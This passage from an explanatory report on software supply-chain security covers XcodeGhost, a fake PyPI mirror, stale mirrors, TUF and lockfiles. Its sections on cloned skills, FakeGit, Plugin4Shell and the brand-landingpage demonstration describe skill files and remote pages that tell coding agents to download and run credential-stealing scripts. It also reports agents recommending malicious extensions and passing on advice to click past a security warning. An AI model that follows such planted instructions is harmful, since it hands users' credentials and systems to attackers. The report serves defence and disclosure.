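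Xcode builds an app by translating the developer's code and then running a linker, which joins that code to ready-made components from Apple. The attacker added a malicious component named after a genuine one, CoreServices, and changed a settings file so that the linker would always include it. Every iPhone app built with that copy of Xcode then contained the malicious component. The change appeared in the detailed log of each build but not in Xcode's normal display.

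The developers signed these apps with their own keys, and the apps passed Apple's review. One of them was the current version of NetEase Cloud Music. Someone who downloaded it from the App Store got an unaltered, up-to-date copy from the real developer, but it contained unwanted code. Of the five questions about a copy, only the one about its source would have exposed the problem, because the added code wasn't in NetEase's source. Lena's version 1.6 has the same fault, because malware on her laptop added a line before she signed it.

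Palo Alto Networks' follow-up, *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps*, reported more than 39 infected apps, including versions of WeChat and the taxi app Didi. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 listed 344, and a group called Pangu Team claimed 3,418, but Palo Alto Networks had not checked either figure. The added code sent details such as the device's name, language and network type to the attacker's server. It could also show messages and open web addresses on command. Palo Alto Networks had first reported that XcodeGhost could steal iCloud passwords with a fake prompt. It then found that no version it had seen could do this, though changing a few lines of code would have made it possible.

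An uploader altered Xcode. Baidu only hosted the files, and it deleted the installers after Palo Alto Networks reported them. Developers could have detected the changes, because Apple had signed Xcode, and when the researchers checked the signature on the altered copies, the check listed the extra files. The developers who used those copies evidently had not run that check or had ignored the result, and nothing made them verify the signature before they built and released their apps.

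### A fake PyPI mirror

An attack reported in March 2024 imitated the file server of PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. PyPI stores its files on a separate server with "pythonhosted" in its address, and in February 2024 the attacker registered a similar address with "pypihosted" instead. Checkmarx's *Over 170K Users Affected by Attack Using Fake Python Infrastructure* describes how the attacker used it.

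The site offered an altered copy of colorama, a popular package for coloured text. It contained the genuine code and a short malicious addition, which the attacker had pushed far off the right edge of the screen with blank spaces. The addition fetched programs that recorded keystrokes and stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

The attacker still had to get people to download from the fake site. Python projects usually list the packages they need in a text file, and pip, the standard installer, accepts a full web address in place of a package name. The attacker added the fake address to these lists, often along with many legitimate changes. Anyone reading the list would see a familiar package at a plausible address.

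A Checkmarx researcher told IT Brew (2024) that imitating both the name and the address was new and may have caused some monitoring tools to overlook the site.

The attacker put the lists into malicious projects on GitHub and also took over the account of a Top.gg contributor, probably with stolen browser cookies. Top.gg is a community with more than 170,000 members, which is where the figure in Checkmarx's title comes from. Checkmarx names Top.gg and several individual developers as victims but doesn't give a total number of victims.

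The attacker also uploaded a package called yocolor to PyPI itself, which pulled in the altered colorama from the fake site. According to PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024), the first warning arrived about five hours after the upload, and PyPI removed yocolor after about 40 hours. By then there had been 116 downloads, many by mirrors making routine copies, and some of those copies could outlast the removal. The fake site stayed up longer because PyPI had no power over it. On 6 March, PyPI wrote to the company that had registered the address. The company replied six days later, and the address stopped working on 18 March.

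Comparing the altered colorama with a hash published by PyPI would have exposed the change, but pip followed the list, and that download did not involve the real PyPI.

### Cloned skills and fake MCP servers

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives a day-by-day account of the July 2026 campaign that passed 1.7 million installations. The campaign began on 2 July, when an attacker set up a GitHub organisation named after Paperclip, a popular AI tool, with "get" added to the name, and copied Paperclip's whole public repository into it. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh and one had 2,264 installations. The skill files were still identical to the originals, so a comparison would have found nothing wrong.

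On 11 July, the attacker added the same malicious setup guide in seven places. The guide told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing. The guide also presented the attacker's repository as the only supported source and warned agents against the genuine package. Skills.sh lists skills that remain in their authors' repositories, so the malicious version kept the existing listings and installation counts. That day the skill family was on the site's trending list, with 46,600 installations across six skills.

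The 1.7 million figure is the total number of installations across the whole family, not the number of users. Several of the skills had install counters near 300,000, and many referred to one another or came from the same repository. If most users installed the family together, they did so closer to 300,000 times, with fewer users than that if some installed it more than once. Zenity doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

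The same attacker was much less successful on PyPI. Researchers caught one malicious package in under two hours and another within an hour, whereas the skills stayed malicious for about three weeks before their removal on 2 August. One likely reason is that the PyPI packages contained the stealing program itself, while the skills contained written instructions to fetch it. PyPI also has an established community of researchers who check new uploads.

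The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells security for agents, and Zenity announced a free scanning service along with its findings. But the dates and file histories in Zenity's account are specific enough for others to check. The Next Web also describes a skill that removed Claude's built-in tool for creating skills and installed an imitation without telling the user. An attacker who controlled such a tool could add instructions to every skill a person writes with it, as XcodeGhost added code to apps, although the article doesn't report that this happened.

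FakeGit, an older and larger operation, relied more on imitation than on altered copies. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counts about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. One account's name differed by a single character from an established developer's. One repository copied the name of a skill collection with more than 67,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and had 63 itself.

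One page offered a supposed MCP server for the data service Databricks and advertised 263 tools. The ZIP file behind its download button contained no MCP server, so there was nothing to compare with an original. It contained a one-line launcher, a program for running scripts, and a malicious script disguised as an icon file. The script installed SmartLoader, which then installed a program that steals passwords and active browser sessions. According to The Hacker News (2026), two other research groups had reported earlier in the year that malicious MCP servers were spreading the same malware.

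Island found more than 600 listings for these repositories on public catalogues, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It could not determine whether the catalogues had collected them automatically or the attackers had submitted them. Some catalogues reproduced the repository's page, including the installation instructions and the link to the malware, so users could find the attackers' instructions on a site the attackers didn't control. The operation's 14 million downloads come from about 200 repositories of all kinds, so they can't be used to count the people who downloaded a fake skill or MCP server.

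Agents also found the repositories. Island asked Claude Code for a free skill for writing film-style prompts. In one run, Claude Code recommended a harmless skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its instructions, including the advice to click past a security warning. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the skill. Gemini and ChatGPT each recommended a malicious MCP server when asked for one that works with Walmart. Island doesn't give the number of runs, so the tests don't show how often agents recommend malicious extensions.

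### Tampering by the mirror itself

Of these cases, Mumayi comes closest to tampering by an operator. Seven of the 25 files from that store had lost their developers' signatures, and all seven had the same replacement certificate, although the apps came from several unrelated companies. An operator who altered apps in bulk would leave that pattern, but so would a single uploader who submitted all seven, and Ng and colleagues could not tell which had happened.

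Neither account of the 2024 attack describes an established PyPI or npm mirror altering a package. The mirrors in PyPI's account only copied what PyPI offered. This is weak evidence that mirrors are honest, because both accounts concern a different attack, and an operator who altered a file for a few chosen users would be hard to catch.

Catching the operator of a skill mirror would be even harder. Whoever altered the apps on Mumayi had to replace each developer's signature, and researchers could see the new one years later without knowing anything else about the file. A skill usually has no signature. Altered copies are also common, because people routinely reuse skills by copying and editing SKILL.md. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) notes that registries don't track which skill came from which. If a mirror's operator added a sentence to invoice-sorter, the result would look like any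 other edited copy, and only someone with Lena's original could find the added sentence.

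## Stale copies: how PyPI and npm mirrors keep withdrawn code

A mirror can harm its users without altering any files. If PyPI removes a malicious package but a mirror keeps its copy, people who install from the mirror still get the malware. A hash check would pass because the copy is identical to what the attacker uploaded. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on the Chinese mirrors of PyPI and npm.

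### How a mirror follows its registry

*Investigating Package Related Security Threats in Software Registries* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of mirror. One copies the whole registry and regularly checks its index for changes. The other fetches a package only when a user requests it, then caches it for later users. The second kind holds fewer packages, but a cached copy can remain after the registry removes the original unless the mirror checks the registry again.

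Many full copies of PyPI use a program called bandersnatch. PyPI gives each project a serial number that rises whenever the project changes. According to its documentation, bandersnatch fetches these numbers, then gets the file locations and hashes needed to download the packages. Suppose the PDF library that Lena's invoice-sorter requires is called pdf-totals. When its publisher releases version 2.0, the serial number rises, and bandersnatch finds the new file on the project's list and downloads it.

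If PyPI deletes the whole project, there is no list to fetch. Bandersnatch detects that the project is gone but leaves the old files in place. To remove them, the operator has to run a separate command, either "delete" for one package or "verify" with deletion switched on for the whole mirror. One operator's full clean-up shrank the mirror from 17.7 TB to 13.3 TB, so about a quarter of the stored data was surplus.

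Mirroring programs are cautious about deleting packages because a program that deleted its copy whenever PyPI returned "not found" could wipe out good packages during a fault. A missed addition is easy to repair on the next run. Some operators also want to keep everything, for example to build a research archive.

Bandersnatch once had a setting that applied PyPI's deletions to a mirror. A sample configuration preserved by OpenDev has the setting on, with a note that operators of official mirrors need to leave it on. PyPI has since deprecated official mirrors, according to *PEP 458*, a proposal for securing PyPI's downloads (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013).

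### Deleted, yanked, quarantined and deprecated

"Removed" can mean several things on PyPI. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), by an analyst at CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, describes how these removal states developed.

| State | Meaning | What a PyPI user can install | What a mirror has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | The owner or PyPI's administrators removed a release or a whole project | Nothing by that name or version | Remove its copy |
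| Yanked | The owner withdrew one release but left it available to projects that depend on it | Normally only that exact version, on request | Copy the mark |
| Quarantined | Administrators are investigating the project | Nothing while the block lasts | Hide the project, and restore it if the administrators clear it |
| Deprecated | The project is obsolete | Everything, as before | Copy the mark |

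A yank changes information about a project that still exists, so a mirror should pick it up as it would a new release. A deletion is harder to copy. When npm's staff remove a malicious package, they unpublish all its versions and publish a placeholder numbered 0.0.1-security under the same name. This gives mirrors something new to fetch, but they must still remove the old versions.

PyPI's administrators routinely block the name of a package they remove as malicious, but if an owner deletes a harmless package, someone else can register its name. Gu and colleagues found that some mirrors would then replace the old copy with the new package. If an attacker registers the name, users who relied on the mirror's outdated but harmless copy could receive the attacker's code at the next synchronisation.

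### The time a mirror adds

In a hypothetical example, an attacker publishes a malicious package called pdf-total, one letter short of the real library's name. A mirror synchronises with PyPI every half hour, but its operator has to delete withdrawn packages manually.

| Event | PyPI | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Package appears | Monday 2 March, 09:00 | Monday 2 March, 09:30 |
| Package disappears | Tuesday 3 March, 15:00 | Friday 13 March, 15:00 |
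| Time available | 30 hours | 269.5 hours |

The extra exposure is the delay in removal minus the delay in copying. The mirror receives the package half an hour after PyPI and removes it 240 hours after PyPI does, so its users can install the malware for 239.5 hours longer than PyPI's users can. Synchronising every minute would make this slightly worse, because the mirror would copy the malware sooner but still remove it at the same time.

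*Enhance bandersnatch mirror*, a mirror operator's request for automatic deletion, reports a similar timeline. The operator's mirror copied a malicious package called tohoku-tus-iot-automation on 6 March. By 7 March, bandersnatch had detected that PyPI no longer had the package, but it stayed on the mirror until 18 March, when staff noticed it during troubleshooting and deleted it by hand. Checking PyPI more often would not have helped, because bandersnatch had already detected the removal.

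### What researchers found on the mirrors

In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for 2,035 known malicious packages on 14 mirrors. Tsinghua University's mirror had 1,661 of them (82%), Beijing Foreign Studies University's (BFSU) had 80%, Tencent's had 67% and Douban's had 18%. Outside mainland China, the South Korean company Kakao's mirror had 11%.

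The researchers' sampling method inflates these shares. If a package was no longer on PyPI, they looked for it on the Tsinghua, Tencent, Alibaba and Douban mirrors, so a package that had disappeared from all of these was less likely to enter the sample. But the sampling can't explain the large differences between mirrors, because Alibaba's mirror was one of the four sources and had only five of the packages. Some operators evidently kept far less malware than others.

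Over twelve months from January 2021, Gu and colleagues compared six registries with 17 mirrors, mostly in China, and called packages that remained only on a mirror "ghost packages". They found 51,387 on Douban's PyPI mirror and 32,616 on Tsinghua's. For npm, they found 11,763 on Alibaba's mirror and 2,363 on Huawei's. Outsiders could have overwritten these packages by registering the abandoned names, but antivirus scans and manual checks found no malware in them. Most withdrawn code is therefore probably harmless, although a separate check found 1,210 packages on Alibaba's npm mirror that npm had marked as malicious.

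The mirrors' index pages listed the ghost packages like any others, so an installer could find them by name. It could also install one the user hadn't requested if another package required it. In December 2021, someone published a package called pydspace, which contained no malware but required matlabengineforpython, a package PyPI had removed as malicious in March. Installing pydspace from PyPI failed with an error because the required package was missing. On the Douban and Tsinghua mirrors, the installation succeeded and also installed the malware.

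Two later scans with IntelliRadar, a malware-tracking system, on 1 April 2024 and 5 January 2025 found more than 2,000 malicious packages on the Tsinghua, Tencent, Douban and BFSU mirrors. These four addresses led to only two mirrors, because Douban redirected its users to Tencent and BFSU redirected its users to Tsinghua.

The operators confirmed the findings. Tencent's staff cleaned up the packages and synchronised again. They also asked the researchers for a way to get the latest list automatically, which suggests they didn't have one. Tsinghua's team replied that most of the packages no longer existed on PyPI, but the synchronisation mechanism had kept the mirror from deleting them. The team was removing them in batches with third-party tools.

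A list of deleted names would not show which packages were malware. In *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, a discussion among Python developers, the founder of an archive asked whether PyPI logged its reasons for deletions and learned that it did not. A mirror operator who wants to remove malware but keep harmless old releases therefore needs another source, such as the Open Source Security Foundation's public list of malicious packages.

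### Deleted files on PyPI's own servers

PyPI also keeps the files of deleted packages on its storage server, although it removes the packages from the website and the index. According to a correction from PyPI's side in the developers' discussion, it never removes distribution files from storage unless the law requires it, which is very rare.

Marshall (2026), in *Admin on Apache Org Exposed for 2.5 Years via Deleted PyPI Package*, recovered 678,376 files from 150,868 deleted packages that were still on PyPI's storage server. Each file's address contains its hash, which nobody could guess, but PyPI publishes a dataset with the details of every file ever uploaded, including deleted ones, and Marshall used it to reconstruct the addresses. The files contained 190 different passwords, keys and other secrets that still worked. One was a token with administrator access to the GitHub organisations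 of Apache and Astronomer, which revoked it within hours of hearing about it.

Ordinary users are less exposed to these files than to ghost packages on a mirror, because pip looks packages up in the index, where deleted ones no longer appear. Software that has already saved a file's full address can still download it. CERT.at's analyst put a test package on PyPI's test site, added it to a project and then deleted it. The usual installation command failed, but uv, alone among the four installers tested, could still fetch the package from an address saved in the project's lock file.

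People still install deleted packages this way. The umap package's author removed it about two months before the start of 2026, but its last legitimate version was downloaded more than 1,000 more times after 1 January, mostly through uv. These downloads kept other people's projects working. An attacker could exploit the same feature by uploading malware, deleting it before scanners notice it, and publishing a project that still installs it.

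Guo and colleagues found 37 malicious packages with recent downloads in PyPI's records but no copies on any of the 14 mirrors, and concluded that other mirrors must have them. Given the storage finding, some of those downloads may have come directly from PyPI's storage instead.

PyPI told Marshall that it deletes stored files only when someone reports personal information in them, and that deletion has limited effect because mirrors continuously archive packages. Tsinghua's team blamed PyPI's synchronisation mechanism for the packages on its mirror. CERT.at's analyst suggests a compromise in which malicious files stay available to researchers in a different place, with some protection against accidental installation.

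### Freeze and rollback attacks

A hostile operator can also keep a mirror out of date on purpose. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) describes two ways to do this. In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps serving the registry as it was at one moment, so users never learn of later updates. In a rollback attack, which the paper calls a replay attack, the mirror serves an older state than the user has already seen.

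Suppose pdf-totals 2.3 has a flaw that lets a specially made PDF take over the computer, and version 2.4 fixes it. Tom has 2.3. His mirror freezes its index on the day before the fix, so whenever he checks for updates, his installer finds none. Mei's installer has already downloaded an index that lists 2.4, but she hasn't installed the library. When she does, her mirror serves last month's index and she gets 2.3. Most of the installers that Cappos and colleagues studied would not replace an installed package with an older version, so a rollback like this mainly threatened new installations.

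Package signatures don't prevent either attack. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* points out that an old package's signature stays valid after someone finds a vulnerability in the package. An attacker needs only a genuine old file and a way to serve it.

Becoming a mirror operator was easy in 2008. Cappos and colleagues invented a company and an administrator, rented a server for $200 a month, and applied to run mirrors for five Linux distributions, all of which accepted. Military and government computers were among those that connected to the mirrors. The researchers did not attack anyone, but they estimated from the traffic that a hostile mirror could compromise or crash hundreds to thousands of machines a week.

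Many distributions checked automatically whether their mirrors were current. According to Cappos and colleagues, a mirror operator could evade this check by recognising the checking server's address and sending it current files while sending old ones to other visitors. The same method would work against researchers who use a known address to scan mirrors for withdrawn packages.

### How expiring metadata limits both attacks

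Cappos and colleagues proposed that installers reject any index older than the last one they accepted, which stops rollbacks, and that every index carry an expiry date, which limits freezes. The Update Framework (TUF), a system for securing software updates, uses both methods. PEP 458 would add TUF to PyPI, and an installation would then go roughly as follows.

1. The installer comes with a root file, which lists the public keys allowed to sign the other files. It accepts a newer root file only if enough holders of the existing root keys have signed it.

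2. It downloads a small timestamp file, which PyPI signs again whenever anything changes and which expires after one day. The installer checks the signature and the expiry date, and rejects the file if its version number is lower than the last one it saw. The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot file.

3. The snapshot file gives the current version number of every list of packages. A mirror therefore can't combine today's list for one package with last year's list for another.

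4. The installer downloads the list that covers pdf-totals. This contains the hash of every file currently available for it.

5. The installer downloads the package itself, from PyPI or anywhere else, and compares its hash with the one on the list.

If Tom's mirror froze on Monday at 09:00, its timestamp file would expire by Tuesday at 09:00. The mirror couldn't sign a new file without PyPI's key, so Tom would get an error instead of being wrongly told he was up to date. Mei's installer would reject last month's index because of its lower version number. On a new computer, the installer would have no earlier number to compare, but it would still reject the index because it had expired.

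The same rules would deal with withdrawn packages. Under PEP 458, a file that is on none of the signed lists counts as non-existent. Once PyPI took pdf-total off its list, an installer that checked the lists would refuse the package within a day, even if the mirror never deleted it. In the invented timeline, such an installer would accept the package for at most 24 hours after PyPI removed it, instead of 240.

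However, TUF can't make a mirror update. An honest mirror that synchronised once a week would produce errors on most days, so PEP 458 expects mirrors to synchronise daily. The proposal also assumes that attackers don't have the signing key PyPI keeps online, since someone who stole it could sign a list containing malware. A malicious package that nobody has noticed yet would be on the signed list like any other.

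Another drawback is the size of the lists. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017) found in *Mercury* that existing defences against rollback would make each user of a large registry download metadata two to three times the size of an average package. PEP 458 reduces this by dividing PyPI's files among 16,384 lists, so that an installer needs only a few small ones. Its 2019 estimate is that the metadata adds 5–9% per package for returning users and 69% for new ones.

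### Whether PyPI uses it

PyPI appears not to have deployed TUF. PEP 458 dates from September 2013 and is marked "Accepted", but work on it was delayed until the Python Software Foundation secured funding. It was still not in production in July 2024, according to a talk description from EuroPython (2024). By May 2025, PyPI's developers had completed 38 of the 52 tasks in di's *Roadmap for PEP 458* (2022). The work on pip, described in jku's *Implement PEP-458* (2020), was blocked by the remaining tasks.

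Some of the delay comes from how hard it is to add a security system to old software. Pip's maintainers worried that TUF would take over downloading files and that pip would lose control of features such as progress bars. One wrote that pip's code was already so complex that even its core maintainers struggled to follow it.

Deployment might not protect people who use mirrors, either. PEP 458 assumes that pip would check only downloads from PyPI, though it could optionally support other sources. Under jku's plan, pip would ship with the initial TUF metadata for PyPI's address and treat repositories without such metadata as it does now. A user in China who set pip to a mirror's address might therefore get no TUF check unless someone supplied metadata for that address.

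### Withdrawn skills and MCP servers

The MCP Registry makes withdrawals easier for mirrors to track. When a server is withdrawn, the maintainers keep its record and change the status field to "deleted", or to "deprecated" in milder cases. The Model Context Protocol documentation also describes a query that returns only the servers updated since a given time. An aggregator that runs this query every hour should receive a withdrawal as a changed record, so it doesn't have to check for missing ones.

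The maintainers recommend that aggregators keep each server's status up to date, but removing deleted servers is optional. An aggregator could therefore follow the recommendation and still list a server withdrawn for malware, with a small label or none.

A record can also change without affecting the program it points to. Suppose Lena offers invoice-sorter as an MCP server, listing it in the MCP Registry and hosting the program on PyPI, and an attacker uploads a malicious version. If the MCP Registry's maintainers mark the record as deleted, the malicious version stays on PyPI until Lena or PyPI's administrators remove it. Even then, a copy can remain on a PyPI mirror. A user whose aggregator updates hourly may still install the malicious version if pip is set to a mirror that doesn't delete what PyPI deletes.

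Whether a ClawHub mirror keeps withdrawn skills depends largely on whether it stores copies or fetches each skill on request. SkillHub stores copies, so a skill that disappears from ClawHub would stay on SkillHub until Tencent's software or staff deleted it. The official China mirror may avoid the problem if it uses ClawHub's live catalogue. Anyone can test a mirror by requesting omnicogg, the malicious skill that ClawHub removed after Unit 42's report. If the mirror still supplies it, the mirror has missed at least that removal.

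Skills are also easy to freeze or roll back, because the format has no signed, expiring list of current versions.

### When delay protects

Installing only slightly older releases can protect users from malware, because other users and scanners often find it within hours or days of its release. Yocolor, the malicious package from the fake PyPI mirror attack, was on PyPI for about 40 hours, so a user who never installed anything less than a week old would have avoided it.

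The argument for a waiting period is strongest for popular packages that people update automatically. PyPI (2026) described an attack that put malware into two existing projects, LiteLLM and Telnyx. The malware ran during installation and stole credentials. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, which attackers have to trick people into choosing. LiteLLM and Telnyx already had users, who could have received the malicious releases just by updating. A waiting period longer than the time it took to remove those releases would have protected them.

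Waiting works less well against malware that stays hidden. In Guo and colleagues' data, 28% of the malicious packages went undiscovered for more than two months, and one, pyscrapy, lasted five years. The cloned Paperclip skills stayed malicious for about three weeks, so a seven-day wait would only have delayed the infection. If everybody waited, fewer victims would report problems during the first week, although scanners and researchers could still examine new releases then.

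A slow mirror is a poor substitute for a waiting period. Suppose a mirror copies PyPI's exact state once a week, including deletions, and a malicious package is on PyPI for 40 hours. The chance that the weekly copy falls within those 40 hours is 40/168, or about 24%. If it does, the mirror offers the malware for a week, until the next copy. The malware is less likely to be on the mirror than on PyPI but stays there longer, so the average exposure is 24% of 168 hours, or 40 hours, the same as on PyPI. If the mirror never removes packages that PyPI has deleted, there is a 24% chance that the malware stays indefinitely.

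A waiting period works better because it delays only additions. The installer ignores releases less than a week old but still uses the registry's current index, which no longer lists the malware when the week ends. A typical bandersnatch mirror instead copies new packages quickly and keeps deleted ones.

The same wait does harm when the new release is a security fix. If attackers are already using the flaw in pdf-totals 2.3, a user who waits a week to install 2.4 stays exposed for that week. A sensible policy therefore exempts urgent fixes, but somebody has to decide which releases qualify, since an attacker can also describe malware as an urgent fix.

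Dated snapshots are another form of deliberate delay. An organisation installs only from the registry as it stood on a chosen day, so that a project built today will build the same way next month. The archive in the developers' discussion, run by the company StableBuild, takes daily snapshots of PyPI and also offers packages that PyPI has since deleted. One of its founders complained that Google had repeatedly withdrawn versions of its jaxlib library and broken other people's projects. In reply, a developer warned that the archive probably contained a lot of malware and gave yocolor as an example. StableBuild then added warnings for packages on the public list of malicious ones.

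Companies can now use snapshots for agent extensions too. *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager* (Allen, 2026) presents a commercial product that serves public and internal plugins "pinned to a snapshot you control". If a company's snapshot includes a plugin that its author withdraws the next day, staff will keep getting it until someone changes the snapshot or blocks the plugin. The company therefore needs to check the snapshot against current withdrawals every day, even if it updates the plugins only once a month.

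## Pinning an extension to one exact version

Pinning an extension means recording the hash or commit of one exact version in advance and accepting nothing else, so that a mirror can't swap the file unnoticed. Package installers usually keep these records in a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a project uses.

### How a lockfile makes an untrusted mirror usable

Suppose the script in Lena's invoice-sorter needs the library pdf-totals. Lena installs version 2.4 from PyPI, and her software writes the file's SHA-256 hash into a lockfile, which she gives to Tom. Tom has set pip to use a mirror. When pip downloads version 2.4 from the mirror, it computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the lockfile. If the mirror's operator has changed even one character, the hashes differ and pip stops with an error. The operator can still refuse to deliver the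 file, but pip will reject any substitute.

This works because the hash and the file reached Tom by different routes. If Tom instead makes the lockfile himself while pip is set to the mirror, the mirror's operator controls the hash, whether Tom's software copies it from the mirror's index or computes it from the mirror's file. If the operator has altered pdf-totals, the lockfile contains the altered file's hash, and every later installation passes the check. Tom knows only that he will keep getting the file he got the first time. This is trust on first use, as when Mei's phone accepted the repackaged Android app.

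Tom can easily check the hash against another source because it is short. Someone with a slow connection to PyPI can look up the hash there and download the large file from the mirror. A colleague who uses PyPI can also try Tom's lockfile, and would get an error if PyPI's file differed from the mirror's. Checking a second mirror helps only if it is independent of the first. Douban's PyPI mirror, for example, redirected its users to Tencent's, so the hashes from those two would always have matched. Public checksum records can make these comparisons automatic.

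The lockfile also has to come from someone the user trusts. In the fake PyPI mirror attack, the attacker edited the lists of packages that projects install, and could easily have added a hash that matched the altered colorama.

### Package hashes and commit pins

Agents often install plugins straight from Git repositories, where the pin is a commit hash instead of the hash of a package file.

| | pip file with hashes | npm lockfile | Commit pin in a plugin marketplace |
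|---|---|---|---|
| What the hash covers | One package file | One package file | All the repository's files at one moment, and their history |
| Usual hash function | SHA-256 | SHA-512 | SHA-1 |
| Who normally records it | The user's project | The user's project | The marketplace's operator |
| Other packages the code needs | Each must have its own hash | Each normally has its own hash | Covered only if their files are in the repository |

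If a requirements file includes a hash for any package, pip requires one for every package, including dependencies. Npm records each file's hash and address in a lockfile by default. When that address points to the official registry, npm normally replaces it with the registry the user has configured, so the same lockfile also works with a mirror.

A commit is Git's record of a project at one moment. Its hash depends on the contents of every file and on the hash of the commit before it, so committing a one-sentence change to SKILL.md produces a new hash. Branches and tags are labels that people with enough access can move to another commit. Red Hat recommends that plugin authors point users to tagged releases and protect the tags, since an attacker could otherwise move one to a malicious commit.

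The SHA-1 hashes Git uses to identify commits are weaker than the hashes pip and npm use. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Git has since adopted a version of SHA-1 that detects this kind of attack. There is no known way to create a different commit with the same hash as one an honest author has already made. A dishonest author could still try to prepare two versions with the same hash in advance.

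A full copy of Lena's Git repository has the same commit hashes as the original, so any Git server that hosts a copy can supply the pinned commit. A store that offers only a ZIP file of the skill's folder leaves out the history, so a user can't recompute the commit hash from the ZIP alone to check it against the pin.

A Claude Code marketplace is a catalogue that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. According to Anthropic's documentation, an entry for a plugin in a Git repository can include a commit hash. This contradicts Red Hat's August 2026 statement that the marketplace offered no pinning by content hash, although the statement fits entries that omit the optional hash. An entry for a plugin on npm has fields for a version number and a registry address but not for a hash, so whoever runs that registry controls what the version contains.

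The catalogue is harder to pin than the plugins in it. A user can choose a branch or tag of the marketplace but not a commit. Marketplaces also provide automatic updates, according to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*. The operator can therefore replace a plugin's pin, and agents that update automatically will use the new one. A commit pin in a catalogue protects users from changes by the plugin's author, but they still have to trust the marketplace. If they get the catalogue from an unofficial copy, they also have to trust whoever made it, because that person could have changed both the repository's address and the hash.

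### Plugin4Shell

A correct pin protects users only if the client checks that it received the pinned version. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, each agent requested the commit the marketplace had pinned from Git but never confirmed that it had received that commit.

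Git accepts several kinds of names for a version of a project, and the same text can match more than one kind. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this ambiguity to make Git supply code other than the pinned version. Git reported no error, and the agent treated that code as the pinned version. Pip avoids this mistake because it checks the hash of the file it receives.

Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the missing check takes one line of code. After Git finishes, the agent looks up which commit is in the folder and stops if it isn't the pinned one.

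An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, and could be, for example, a dishonest author, someone who had stolen a maintainer's login, or a new owner. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and its reviewers had read every line of the pinned commit. If automatic updates were on, the user didn't have to click anything, as Sakis notes in *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

AIR says that a marketplace can't fully fix the problem because the agent turns the pin into files. A marketplace could block the variant that affected Claude Code, Codex and Copilot by accepting only repositories on hosts that reject the misleading names, which in practice means GitHub. This would not block the Gemini CLI variant. Plugins hosted on GitHub apparently could not be used against the other three agents, which qualifies AIR's headline claim of "millions of agents affected". A copy of the same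 plugin on a regional Git host may not have had that protection.

The latest available status comes from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | First fixed version | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Fixed; Anthropic confirmed this to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Fixed; AIR verified this on 12 August |
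| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No sign of a fix in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it and told AIR it would not be patched |

OpenAI's changelog mentions the new check, but the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't. Digital Matters also found no security advisory from any of the four companies and no CVE number, the standard identifier for tracking known flaws. A company that relied on release notes or CVE lists to decide when to update Claude Code would have had no warning before AIR published its findings.

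### Remote instructions that a pin doesn't cover

A pin covers only the files in the extension. If a skill tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page, as money-radar does, whoever controls that page can change the agent's behaviour without changing the hash.

AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page with Google's Stitch tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository of 156 skills that had around 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Scanners from Cisco and Nvidia and those used by skills.sh all rated the skill safe, according to The Hacker News (2026).

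The skill instructed the agent to install Stitch by following documentation on a website that AIR controlled, whose address resembled the name of Google's tool. At first, the link led to the genuine documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker's script could have read files or reached a company's internal systems.

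Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious code in the skill's file. The file instructed the agent to treat the online documentation as the "ground truth", install whatever was missing and avoid bothering the user with technicalities. An honest author might write all of this for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have needed to know Google's real address to notice. The file was still public in September.

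AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. No one outside the company has confirmed the figure, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. The method doesn't depend on that figure. Hoppe could inspect the file independently, and The Hacker News reports that the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

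A link can also become dangerous without the skill's author intending it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that another security vendor, Manifold Security, found placeholder web addresses in 349 skills and 359,000 GitHub files that now redirected visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors were redirected, so a scanner that followed the link might reach a harmless page.

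An author can avoid much of this risk by putting the instructions in the skill's folder, where the pin covers them. If the documentation has to stay online, the skill can include the page's expected hash, and the agent can refuse a page that doesn't match. This would be a nuisance for documentation that changes every week. Checking a hash can't work for a remote MCP server, whose answers are supposed to vary. Red Hat points out that pinning a plugin that connects to such a server pins only the server's address.

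### Abandoned repositories

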